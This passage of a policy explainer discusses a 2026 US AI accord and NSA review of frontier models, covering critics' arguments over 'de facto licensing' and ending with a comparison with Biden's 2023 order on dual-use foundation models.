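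The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, so it closely resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023. The main addition is the outside auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text leaves room for later legislation.

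### Is it a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that several steps together created a license, though no single one did. The government sets a secret standard, decides with the developer who gets early access, and has shown what may happen to a company that releases a model it dislikes. After June 12, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that month that the White House was also publicly pressing Meta to submit its models.

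Adam Conner, who wrote both the think tank's article and the October one, worries more about abuse than about the restrictions themselves. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. He could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it restricted the company's models. Because the letter was secret, outsiders could not check whether the dispute and the restrictions were connected.

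Some people who usually want less regulation made similar criticisms. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

Kristian Stout, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), praised the order for treating AI as a security matter "without pretending every model should need a federal permission slip". He also liked its attention to capabilities and to getting good models to defenders. A rural hospital benefits more from using a model like Mythos to find its own weak points before criminals do than from only hearing about the danger. The government can also test a model itself under the order, which provides better evidence than a company's summary of its own tests.

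Stout, writing before the export controls, also had reservations. He said a review with classified benchmarks was "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later", and he doubted that each new model added enough risk to justify its own federal review. Ropes & Gray wrote that when most leading companies join a voluntary program, the others come under pressure to join, and that foreign developers may not want to give a model to an American spy agency.

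"De facto licensing" describes the four weeks after June 12 fairly well. One company lost the use of its best models until the government was satisfied, and another waited for clearance. But both episodes happened before the framework existed, and there is no public record of the government blocking a model under it. An ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. The process the two companies faced had none of these, so "discretionary veto" would be a better name. Their absence made the process easier to abuse against a single company, though perhaps harder to abuse on a large scale.

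Some critics would let the government keep this power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions. This seems like the right direction, because a government that finds a dangerous model will look for a legal way to stop it. A power designed for this would be safer than export law, which reached American users only because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality.

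### The two categories side by side

| | Dual-use foundation model, 2023 | Covered frontier model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Broad definition in section 3(k), with reports due above 10^26 operations | A classified benchmark of cyber capability |
| Agency | The Commerce Department, through BIS | The NSA director decides, after consulting other agencies |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act, section 705 | No specific statute; companies volunteer |
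| Duty | Report on training plans, weights, security and test results | None; a developer may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Publicity | Public criteria, confidential reports | Classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control; other serious risks | Cyberattacks |

The government would also learn about models at different times under the two orders. Biden's order covered plans for training, whereas Trump's framework reportedly involves officials shortly before launch, when they can examine a finished model but have much less time to prepare for it.

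Suppose a company trains a closed general model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model is very good at virology but mediocre at hacking. Under the 2023 order, the company would have reported the training run and the model's test results on biological weapons. Under the 2026 order, the model falls outside the category, and the government learns of its skill in virology only if the company discloses it, perhaps through its voluntary agreement with NIST. Suppose another company spends $500,000 distilling a small closed model that excels at breaking into computers. Biden's thresholds would not have covered this model. The NSA's benchmark could identify it, but only if the company asked for the test.
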